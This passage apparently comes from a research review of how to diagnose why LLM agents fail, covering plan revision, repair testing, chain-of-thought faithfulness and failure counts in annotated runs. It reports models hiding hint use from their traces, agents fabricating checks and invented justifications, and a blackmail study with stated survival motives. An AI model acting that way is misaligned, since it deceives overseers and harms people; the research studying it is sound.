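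Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures of ordinary agents. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are weak evidence of self-conditioning, because they looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent that fails to revise its plan often repeats them too.

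Later experiments suggest that reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it and asked for a new one. On average across four sets of competition mathematics problems, the wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86% to 83% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 96% to 94%. The accuracy of the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51% to 18%. The open-weight models were usually less accurate even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. Unlike in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the draft contained a full line of reasoning about the same problem, which gives a model more to copy.

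*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports larger drops, in conversations where nothing indicated that the earlier answers were wrong. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding across Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In small open-weight models, it fell further as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

An agent that repeats a failed tool call may be copying recent text rather than sticking to its plan. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), very small models became more likely to repeat a failed call once it appeared in their context, and marking the call as failed didn't help. Running a fresh copy of the agent with the old plan but without the failed calls would help distinguish the two explanations.

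### Blocking a commitment or undoing it

Researchers can also change how an agent commits during a run. *DeepRewind*, which tracks what depends on each commitment, tries to block risky commitments as well as roll back those that later evidence undermines. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, GPT-4o estimates four numbers between 0 and 1: how far the conclusion would narrow the rival answers (κ), how much contrary evidence it would hide (λ), how much work the agent would have to redo if it were wrong (γ), and how likely later research is to expose a mistake (TC). The system blocks the commitment if

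(κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − TC) > 0.35

or if the evidence for and against the conclusion is closely balanced. Suppose the first three numbers average 0.8. If later research has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake, the risk is 0.4 and the system blocks the commitment. If the chance is 70%, the risk is 0.24 and the agent can go ahead. A commitment that would be hard to undo is more acceptable when the agent is likely to find out soon that it was wrong.

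The researchers tested blocking and rollback separately, with GPT-4o as the research agent. Recall on DRBench, a set of research tasks, is the share of the expected findings that appeared in the agent's report.

| Version | Recall | Commitments later overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Rollback only | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Blocking only | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Both | 19.6% | 13.1% |

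Blocking helped more than rollback, but this doesn't show that the agent's main problem was poor deliberation. Blocking stops the agent from settling a question too soon, while rollback deals with plans that it should have revised. But an agent that never makes a commitment never has to revise it, so blocking would also help an agent that deliberated well and was bad at revising.

The last column can't show which failure occurred, because it counts every commitment that later evidence overturned, including those that were reasonable at the time. The researchers also didn't check whether GPT-4o's four estimates were accurate. When the graph lacked a dependency, rollback sometimes left a stale conclusion in place.

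Another of their experiments gives better evidence that early commitments affect what follows. They listed five rival answers to each question and started the agent from the least plausible one. Without DeepRewind, recall fell from 16.2% to 12.9%, and the share of commitments that later evidence overturned rose from 31.7% to 46.4%. With DeepRewind, recall fell only from 19.6% to 17.9%.

### Why a successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis

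Evaluators often test a diagnosis by trying to repair the run. *DoVer* (2025) tests a suspected cause by intervening in the run, while *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) intervenes at individual steps to score how responsible each was for the failure. A successful repair shows that the change was enough to rescue the run, but the agent may not have made the mistake that the change was meant to fix.

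In the first Lyon run, the agent overlooked the cheap train and chose a flight. Suppose the evaluator pauses the run before payment and tells the agent to compare every option again, and the agent then finds the train and succeeds. No new information had arrived, so the agent's only mistake was its original choice, and the success does not prove that it had failed to revise its plan.

A repair can also work because it gives the model another try. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, separated these effects in 177 faulty programs written by three models. The models either rewrote the lines that failing tests pointed to, rewrote the same number of unrelated lines, or wrote a new program without seeing the old one. Rewriting the suspect lines succeeded in about 4% of attempts and rewriting unrelated lines in about 1%, so targeting the suspect lines probably helped,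 although the difference wasn't clear for any single model. Writing a new program succeeded in 10%. When rewriting suspect lines, the models reproduced the deleted code exactly in almost half of their attempts.

These were single programs, and targeted repairs may do better in agent runs. Jha cites a study of 536 failures by teams of agents, in which returning to a chosen step and intervening there repaired 20% of the runs, while rerunning the task without guidance repaired 7%. The agents in that study redid everything after the chosen step, whereas Jha's models could change only a few lines.

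*Repair or Resample?* (2026) also found that unguided reruns repaired more failures than asking the agents to reflect on their mistakes or adding a critic. In one rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer of 30% but acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns rather than the evidence the task required. An evaluator who checked only the answer would have counted this as a repair.

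On AppWorld, Pakhomov and colleagues found that a note with no useful content raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by almost seven points. An evaluator who tests a repair should therefore compare it with a plain rerun from the same point and with a neutral note of the same length. Suppose the original agent in the Lyon run succeeds in 30% of plain reruns, 60% of reruns with a neutral note, and 90% of reruns with a reminder that the train has sold out. Only half of the reminder's 60-point gain then comes from its content.

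## What if the written reasoning does not reflect how the model decided?

Evaluators often diagnose a failure from the agent's reasoning trace, the text the agent wrote before it acted. A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the action. An unfaithful trace can mislead an evaluator about both poor deliberation and failure to revise plans.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lyon for under €120 a night. The agent writes that the first hotel is too far from the station, the second costs too much, and the third is close and within budget. It books the third. An evaluator who reads this would probably conclude that the agent generated three options and weighed them sensibly. She can test whether the written comparison affected the choice by deleting it or replacing it with an argument for the first hotel. If the model still books the third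 hotel just as often, the written comparison had no effect. The model may have compared the hotels in its internal computation, or it may book whichever hotel comes last on the page, and the written comparison is not evidence for either explanation.

The same problem affects missed revisions. In the second run from Paris to Lyon, suppose the agent writes "The 15:00 train is sold out, so I will update the plan" and then emails an itinerary with the 15:00 train. Taken literally, the sentence means that the agent noticed the sold-out message, believed it and reopened its plan, but failed to carry the change through. If the agent sends the same email whether or not that sentence is in its trace, the sentence is not evidence that it reconsidered anything. The agent still missed a revision, because the email is wrong given what the history contained, but the evaluator can't tell from the trace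 at which point the revision failed.

### How often traces leave out what mattered

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two 2023 papers that demonstrated the problem. Turpin and colleagues showed that a model could take its answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justified the answer on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short or put mistakes in them, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that, in one family of models, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its trace more than smaller and larger models did. A large model may need written reasoning less, so low dependence on a trace doesn't always mean that the trace is misleading.

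In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models trained to reason at length multiple-choice questions with added hints, and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, its written reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

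Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The table omits one type, which only reordered the options and rarely worked. The third column is based on Claude Sonnet 4's judgments of whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The fourth is based on a program that searched for key phrases, with three other models voting on unclear cases.

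| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (key phrases first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

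The first row matters most for plan revision, because a model that learns of its own earlier answer is in a similar position to an agent with an earlier plan. By Sonnet 4's count, models acknowledge this influence least often in their traces. But that rate may be too low, because Young compared one answer with the hint and one without, and some answers may have changed for other reasons. These unrelated changes distort the rate most when a hint rarely works, and only 650 of 5,976 answers changed with this one.

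With Sonnet 4 as the judge, overall rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates therefore depend heavily on the test and may not hold for the strongest closed models of 2026.

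A keyword search also found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. An evaluator who saves only the agent's messages to the user loses much of what the agent acknowledged in its reasoning.

### When a trace is more likely to be informative

A reasoning trace can leave out a hint and still be accurate about the rest. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that calling every such omission unfaithful assumes that a step-by-step account could fully describe a model's computation.

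How much a trace reveals also depends on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning. The evaluation organisation METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. A clue that simply gives the answer requires no such reasoning. By the same logic, a trace should be more informative when an agent works out which bookings depend on a cancelled train than when it decides whether to click "Pay".

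Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference between easy and hard questions. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states partway through a trace, and compared them with a second model that read only the text so far. On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the probes could often identify the answer well before the second model could. On the much harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes and the second model improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. The average difference between their rates was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. For GPT-OSS 120B, the difference was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so its traces were less informative than DeepSeek-R1's even on hard questions.

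Traces can also be misleading when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justifying it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. Evaluators therefore have to test a particular trace before relying on it.

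### Editing the trace

The most direct test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the action changes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this on an agent that moved log files, some of which were locked. The researchers created pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, then swapped the reasoning between them. The agent's action appeared to follow the conclusions and plan in the reasoning it received, even when these contradicted the history.

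In a harder version, the file's lock status changed partway through, so the agent had to update what it had read at the start. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to act on the outdated information. It moved the file in 17 pairs when the file was now locked and in only 4 when it was now unlocked. When it wrote its own reasoning first, it moved the file in 4 pairs when the file was now locked and in 37 when it was now unlocked. Writing was part of how this small model updated the information it acted on, and an evaluator could learn something from what it wrote.

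*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that editing the written reasoning of agents in a grid world strongly changed which actions they preferred. Editing a hidden representation that predicted how decisive an agent would be had much less effect. The agents' preferences settled well before the reasoning ended, so the last part of it may contribute little to the choice. Changes in whether an agent's explicit beliefs were correct explained only a small fraction of its changes of action, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that an agent has corrected a belief when it changes its action.

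An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or threaten to expose wrongdoing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised consequences or suggested alternatives. Sentences they wrote or copied from other traces barely changed how often the models made threats. They then restarted the model many times from the same point and kept the sentences it produced that had the desired meaning. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated the threats. Models often ignored or quickly overwrote text that didn't fit what came before.

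The evaluator's argument for the first hotel may have failed for the same reason. Before deciding that the trace had no effect, she should collect continuations in which the model itself argues for the first hotel and check which hotel it then books.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Restarting the model can also measure how much a sentence matters. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generate 100 continuations that keep a sentence S and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence in its place. From the second set, they keep only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from S. They then compare the answers:

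importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both sets, and grows as the distributions become more different. Suppose the agent books the third hotel in 90% of the continuations that keep the sentence "The third hotel is close to the station". If it still books that hotel in 88% of continuations without the sentence, the sentence's importance is about 0.002. If it books it in only 40%, the importance is about 0.75.

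Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 worked on difficult mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that reversed an earlier step, mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer, ranks calculations highest. A calculation may contain the answer, but an earlier planning sentence may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

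After replacing a sentence, the model sometimes expresses the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea is absent from the rest of the trace. They tested four models in the blackmail scenario, using 20 traces from each. Stated motives such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts and barely influenced the action, with an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. Because some sentences in a trace influence the action more than others, an evaluator should test the particular sentence on which her diagnosis depends.

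The same method can reveal influences that a trace leaves out. Macar and colleagues took 40 traces in which a hint had probably changed the answer but the model never mentioned it. They copied longer and longer portions of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, so the hint seems to have biased many small steps rather than a single one. In the team's larger set of traces, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when the model had received a hint. An earlier plan could similarly make an agent reconsider less often, without appearing in the trace as a reason.

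Resampling takes a lot of computation, since the mathematics traces averaged 144 sentences. But an evaluator who needs only the agent's next action can stop each continuation at that action, so she doesn't need to restore the website or bookings every time.

### Plans in the hidden states

Some attribution methods read the hidden states of a judge model, but researchers can also look for a decision in the hidden states of the model that made it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found plans for rhymes inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to follow a line of verse ending in "grab it", internal features (patterns of activity that represent concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of the next line.

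The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed its wording partway through the line to lead up to "habit". When they activated features for a chosen word in a sample of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. These features therefore meet the causal standard for a plan in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and planning a rhyme a few words ahead is much simpler than planning a journey over many tool calls.

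The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59, then explain how it got the answer. It described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. Internally, it had estimated the size of the sum and, in parallel, worked out the last digit. An agent explaining why it kept a plan could likewise describe a familiar method that it never used.

### Decisions before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether models make decisions before writing any reasoning. They trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, taken just before the model began to reason, to predict whether it would call a tool. On two benchmarks, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.90, meaning that, given one case that ended in a tool call and one that didn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 90% of the time.

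To test whether these hidden states affected the decision, the researchers calculated the average difference between the states that preceded a tool call and those that didn't, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference as the model ran. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A vector from an unrelated task reversed no decisions.

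The traces often justified the new decision. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the change to its hidden states, it reasoned that the user might want to set the volume, and set it to 100. On the same benchmark, the change led Qwen3-4B to make 58 new tool calls that two judge models placed in the same category. In 53 of them, the trace supported the call with invented facts, values or intentions.

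This shows that a model can write plausible reasons for a decision that something else strongly influenced. It is weaker evidence that the model had decided before it began to reason. The probe may have detected whether the available tools suited the request, which would predict the decision even if the model hadn't made it yet. The researchers also kept changing the hidden states while the model wrote its reasoning, so the changes affected the reasoning as well as its starting point. With Qwen3-4B, the strongest push towards a tool call reversed 62% of decisions on one benchmark when the model reasoned first and 29% when it didn't, so part of the effect seems to have come through the written reasoning.

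Other decisions become detectable only at the end. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that could act or abstain, and probed its hidden states at four points in the trace. The probes' AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a text-only classifier's (0.631), and rose to 0.976 at the end.

A successful probe may also be detecting the next word instead of a settled decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined traces in which a model mentioned a wrong option before giving the right answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named the wrong option, a probe identified that option 96.6% of the time, while a probe trained to identify the final answer succeeded 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to detect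 than the next option it named. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, so Han and colleagues can't explain the reversal.

Signs that a model is going wrong also need careful interpretation. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), hidden states at the first step of a trace predicted whether the reasoning would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.787. The paper describes this signal as diagnostic, not causal. It may partly reflect how hard the question is, so it doesn't show that the model recognised a mistake and carried on.

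Written second thoughts are a somewhat better sign, but they don't reliably show when a model reconsidered. Boppana and colleagues labelled the steps in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. However, they didn't reliably occur near large changes in the probe's prediction. An agent that writes "Wait" may be less certain than usual, but it may have changed its mind earlier, later or not at all.

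### Settling on an answer, rightly or wrongly

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta tried to detect settling by comparing repeated runs. They ran a ReAct agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires searching for facts in several documents. At each step, they recorded the model's hidden state hᵢ in run i at the last word it wrote, then averaged the similarity over every pair of the n runs:

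similarity = [2 / n(n − 1)] × Σᵢ﹤ⱼ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. If the agent has settled on an approach by step 4, the states should be similar and the runs should then behave alike. Mehta and Datta measured behaviour mainly by how much the number of steps varied between runs of the same question.

Questions with more similar states at step 4 had less variable runs, but the relationship was modest (r = −0.35), accounting for about 12% of the variation. It held for easy questions (r = −0.57) but not for hard ones (r = −0.02). The researchers found the same pattern with two other models, and a stronger one on another set of questions, StrategyQA (r = −0.83 at step 3).

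Differences in what runs retrieve explain much of the relationship between hidden states and variability. Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar text in their context, which makes both their hidden states and their behaviour more alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variability better than the hidden states did (r = −0.63). After the researchers controlled for this similarity, the relationship almost vanished (partial r = 0.09, not statistically significant).

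Similar states also didn't mean the agent was right. The average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions it answered correctly in at least 80% of runs, and 0.932 on another 21 where it was nearly always wrong but mostly gave the same answer. The scores overlapped too much to distinguish the two groups.

Mehta and Datta then added an instruction after step 3 telling the agent to commit to a strategy and not change it. This reduced variability by 28% compared with a neutral instruction of the same length. The reduction was 15% compared with no added instruction, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was 92.3% with no added instruction, 90.2% with the neutral one and 90.8% with the instruction to commit. The neutral instruction raised the similarity of the hidden states from 0.922 to 0.979 without making the runs less variable. Similarity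 can therefore rise just because the runs contain the same new text.

The measure also cannot show that an agent settled too soon. An agent may choose the same hotel in all ten runs because it is clearly the best, or because it read the same misleading review each time. An evaluator would have to add contrary evidence after step 4 and see whether the agent changes its choice to tell these cases apart, and Mehta and Datta did not test this.

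### Diagnoses that don't depend on the trace

An evaluator can avoid relying on the trace by changing the information the agent sees and observing what it does. In the hotel example, she could run the agent 20 times with the original page, 20 times with the third hotel's price raised to €300, and 20 times with the hotels in a different order. If the agent stops booking the third hotel when the price rises, it takes price into account, whatever it wrote. If it always books whichever hotel comes last, even when that hotel is over budget, it has deliberated badly, even if its written comparison looks careful.

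In the train example, she could run the agent from the same point with and without the "sold out" message. Suppose it emails the 15:00 itinerary in 18 of 20 runs without the message and 17 of 20 with it. The message had almost no effect, so the agent is failing to revise its plan, even if every trace contains "I will update the plan". Comparing it with a fresh copy that lacks its history then helps show whether that history is causing the failure.

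Further changes can help locate the point where the revision fails.

| Change to the run | Likely fault if the agent now sends a correct itinerary |
|---|---|
| Repeat the message on a line of its own | It had not noticed the message |
| Add confirmation from the train operator | It had not believed the message |
| Tell it to reconsider the journey, without new facts | It had not reopened the plan |
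| Tell it which later steps depend on the train | It had changed the train but left later steps stale |

These tests overlap, because repeating a message may also prompt the agent to reconsider. The evaluator should start with the smallest change and compare the effect of each change with that of a neutral note. If the agent still fails after all the changes, she can give it only the current options and see whether it chooses well.

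Diagnoses based only on what the agent wrote are less reliable. Wang, Wen and colleagues counted runs in which no agent mentioned the evidence of an error, but an agent may have noticed the evidence without mentioning it. Jeong and colleagues' diagnosis of sampling errors, where an agent's move differs from the one it stated, has a similar weakness. If the statement didn't reflect how the model chose its move, the mismatch may not have been a sampling error.

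Written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model decided can still affect later steps once it is in the agent's history. If the agent writes that it has updated the itinerary when it hasn't, it may later skip the update. An evaluator can test this by deleting the false sentence from the history and leaving everything else unchanged.

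## How common is each failure in recorded runs?

The large studies of failed runs sort errors by where they began or what they looked like, not by whether the agent deliberated badly or failed to revise its plan. Their categories still allow rough estimates of both. In the most detailed sample, about two in five failures began with a wrong choice. In about three in five, the agent received evidence of the error but did not act on it. Before rounding, these figures add up to more than 100%, so some runs contain both.

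### Where errors begin

The sample is the 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied. For each run, an instance of Claude read the whole trajectory and filled in a 38-field form, following a written protocol. It recorded the origin of the failure and had to cite a specific step or line as evidence. The table groups the failures by the phase in which they originated.

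| Phase | What it covers | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Establishing the goal, limits and permissions | 13 |
| Deliberation | Selecting or revising a plan, action or delegation | 24 |
| Execution | Issuing and carrying out an operation | 34 |
| Interpreting results | Reading a result and updating the agent's working state | 10 |
| Verification | Judging validity, progress or completion | 9 |
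| Recovery | Retrying, replanning, restoring or handing over | 4 |
| Finishing | Delivering the result | 1 |

In the 88 runs from Who&When, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the origin and the failure becoming visible was 67% of the run. Claude's reading probably didn't create this pattern, because the benchmark's human labels also tend to fall early, as *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out.

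The origin matched the labelled decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs and came before it in 37, by a median of three steps. In those 37, the plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the labelled step. The origin came later in the other 11 runs. In most of these, the agent had repaired the labelled error and then failed because of a different one, so some failed runs contain successful revisions.

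Claude also recorded what kind of fault each origin was. In 40 runs (42%), it was a wrong decision made with adequate information, the closest match to a deliberation failure. In another 25 (26%), the agent fabricated something, such as by reporting a check it had never done or giving a tool a made-up file path. In ten, the agent misread or dropped an observation. The remaining 20 came from garbled handoffs between agents, defective instructions, tools or the environment.

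Some fabrications are also deliberation failures, since the agent could have looked the fact up. Counting every fabrication would raise the share of deliberation failures from 42% to 68%, but an agent that invents a result may not have weighed any options. Wang and colleagues also found the kind of failure harder to label than anything else in the protocol, and Claude marked only 38 of its records as high confidence.

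### Why the phases don't settle the question

The 24 origins in deliberation and four in recovery don't show that poor choices are six times as common as poor revisions. The deliberation phase covers both choosing a plan and revising one, so some of the 24 could be bad revisions, and replanning also comes under recovery. At least 16 of the 40 wrong decisions must have begun outside deliberation, since only 24 origins were in that phase.

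A missed revision may not involve any recovery step. The agent that reads "sold out" and emails the old itinerary to Lyon never starts to recover, so its error would probably be classed as an execution error. The table also records only the earliest fault, so it omits any missed revision that followed a bad choice.

### Evidence that agents ignored

Events after the error began are a better guide to missed revisions. In 68 of the failed runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared before the run failed. Agents received that evidence and did nothing about it in 60 of the 68 (88%), or about 63% of all failed runs.

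In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already available when the error began, so the agent may have chosen badly. But a failure to revise the plan can produce the same pattern, as in the second Lyon run, where the "sold out" message appears one step before the error.

In the other 36 runs, the evidence arrived only after the error. The published totals don't determine exactly how many of these agents ignored it, but the number must be at least 60 − 32 = 28 and at most 36. So in between 29% and 38% of the failed runs, the agent made an early error and then missed a chance to correct it.

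| What the run contained | Runs | Share of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong decision at the origin | 40 | 42% |
| Contrary evidence that agents received and ignored | 60 | 63% |
| Contrary evidence that arrived after the error and that agents ignored | 28 to 36 | 29% to 38% |
| A response that left at least part of the error in place | 34 | 36% |

A reasonable estimate is therefore that missed revisions occurred in 30% to 60% of these runs. The true figure could be lower, because contrary evidence isn't always enough reason to change a plan, and annotators spot it more easily when they know that the run failed.

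No response fully removed an error, but this is weak evidence of how well agents recover in general, because the sample contains only failed runs and a successful correction often turns a failing run into a successful one. The sample also can't show how common needless revision is, since an agent can waste a lot of effort on replanning and still finish the task.

Missed revisions may be more common in longer runs. Contrary evidence appeared in 90% of the runs by Magentic-One, the hand-crafted team. In those runs, the failure became visible a median of 18 steps after its origin. The automatically assembled teams had shorter runs, with contrary evidence in 64% of them and a median delay of five steps.

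### Failures caused by a content filter

Some failures had a cause outside the agents. In the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found crashes that occurred after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. They then searched the text of all 184 Who&When runs and found such crashes in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%) and none of the 126 algorithm-generated runs. In 25 of the 26, the experiment's software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

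A crash of this kind is neither a deliberation failure nor a revision failure. The benchmark still labels an agent as the source of the failure in all 25 runs: the orchestrator in four and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, in 21. An attribution method can therefore score well on these runs by attributing to an agent a failure that the provider caused.

The crashes may also have made the figures above for ignored evidence in long runs too high. About 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs in the sample of 95 ended with one of these software-written answers, and Claude usually recorded an earlier error as the origin. That error may have been real, but nobody knows whether the agents would have corrected it if the run had continued.

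### Single agents on long tasks

Teams of agents can fail in ways that a single agent can't, such as when a manager passes on the wrong task. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 successful and failed runs by single agents. In 1,851 of these runs the agent worked on tasks in a computer terminal, in 565 on software bugs and in 102 on analyses of biological data. Human annotators marked the first step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time, which reduces hindsight bias. Two annotators working independently agreed fairly well on this step (a kappa of 0.73).

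After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. They must therefore have detected it in the other 61.5%. Even if every successful recovery followed a detection, that leaves at least

61.5% − 30.5% = 31%

of runs in which the agent noticed its mistake and failed anyway. Not all of these are revision failures, because an agent may revise its plan sensibly and then run out of steps or prove unable to do the task.

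The stage at which revision failed depended on the task. Agents fixing software often didn't notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Agents using a terminal more often noticed that something was wrong but didn't recover.

Rahman and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort 6,967 mistakes by type. Invalid actions were the most common, but they were mostly consequences of earlier errors. The mistakes that started failures tended to be in reasoning and planning, so a simple count of mistakes would make poor deliberation look rarer than it is. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Agents that keep to a bad plan would produce this pattern, but hard tasks would also produce clusters of mistakes.

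Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Failure as a Process* that many agents get their first warning too late. They studied 1,184 failed terminal runs by seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half were beyond recovery by about step 12, but half showed no outward sign of trouble until about step 16. If an agent continues with its plan when there is no sign of an error, that doesn't count as a failure to revise.

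This seems to conflict with the finding that most failed runs contained contrary evidence before they failed, but only because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted evidence that appeared at any time before the final failure, even if it came too late to save the run. Zhao and colleagues placed the point of no return where they saw no correct recovery afterwards, so a run that a more attentive agent could have saved still counts as lost. They attribute the decisive errors mainly to agents' false beliefs about their situation, which could come from poor deliberation or from failing to take in new results.

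### Planning and replanning on the web

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, March 2026) tested planning, execution and replanning separately. It used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store. To isolate execution, the researchers gave the agent a plan based on the steps that human experts had marked as essential. Even with this plan, GPT-5 nano succeeded on only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%.

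GPT-5 nano failed about 64% of the tasks even when given a good plan written by a human. It did only slightly worse when it wrote its own plans in a formal planning language. Bad overall plans therefore explain few of its failures. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that more failures originated in execution than in deliberation.

But both failures can occur during execution. Choosing which link to click takes some deliberation, and the agent often did it badly. Its actions changed nothing on the page 34% of the time, and its jumps to a web address led to a page that didn't exist 32% of the time. In about 10% of failures, the agent repeated the same action more than three times despite feedback, which looks like a failure to revise the plan.

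A single round of replanning raised success substantially, so the agent could apparently use what it had learned once told to reconsider. Some of the gain may also have come from having a second try. The software started the replanning whenever a checker found that part of the plan had failed, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would have reconsidered by itself.

After replanning, the agent completed more of the subgoals it set itself, but the share of steps in the human plans that were missing from the formal plans rose from 2% to 15%. An evaluator who scored replanning by comparing the plan with a human reference would have concluded that it made things worse.

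### Mapping published categories onto the two failures

Cemri and Pan (2025) produced the best-known list of agent failures, which sorts failures in teams of agents into 14 modes. Step repetition was the most frequent. The reported percentages add up to 100 even though a run can show several modes, so they are shares of all labels rather than of failed runs.

Wang and colleagues used the same modes to label their 95 runs, assigning an average of 2.9 per run, and counted the runs that contained each one. The table lists the ten modes that occurred in at least five runs, with the failure that each most resembles.

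| Mode | Runs | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 49 | Deliberation, if the agent overlooked a stated requirement |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 44 | Deliberation, if the agent could have checked |
| Incorrect verification | 44 | Either |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | 43 | Neither, if it was a slip |
| Step repetition | 33 | Missed revision, if the results showed that the step wasn't working |
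| Premature termination | 22 | Either |
| Task derailment | 15 | Usually neither, since most cases began with a garbled task description |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 12 | Deliberation |
| Disobeying an assigned role | 7 | Neither |
| Not knowing when to stop | 5 | Either |

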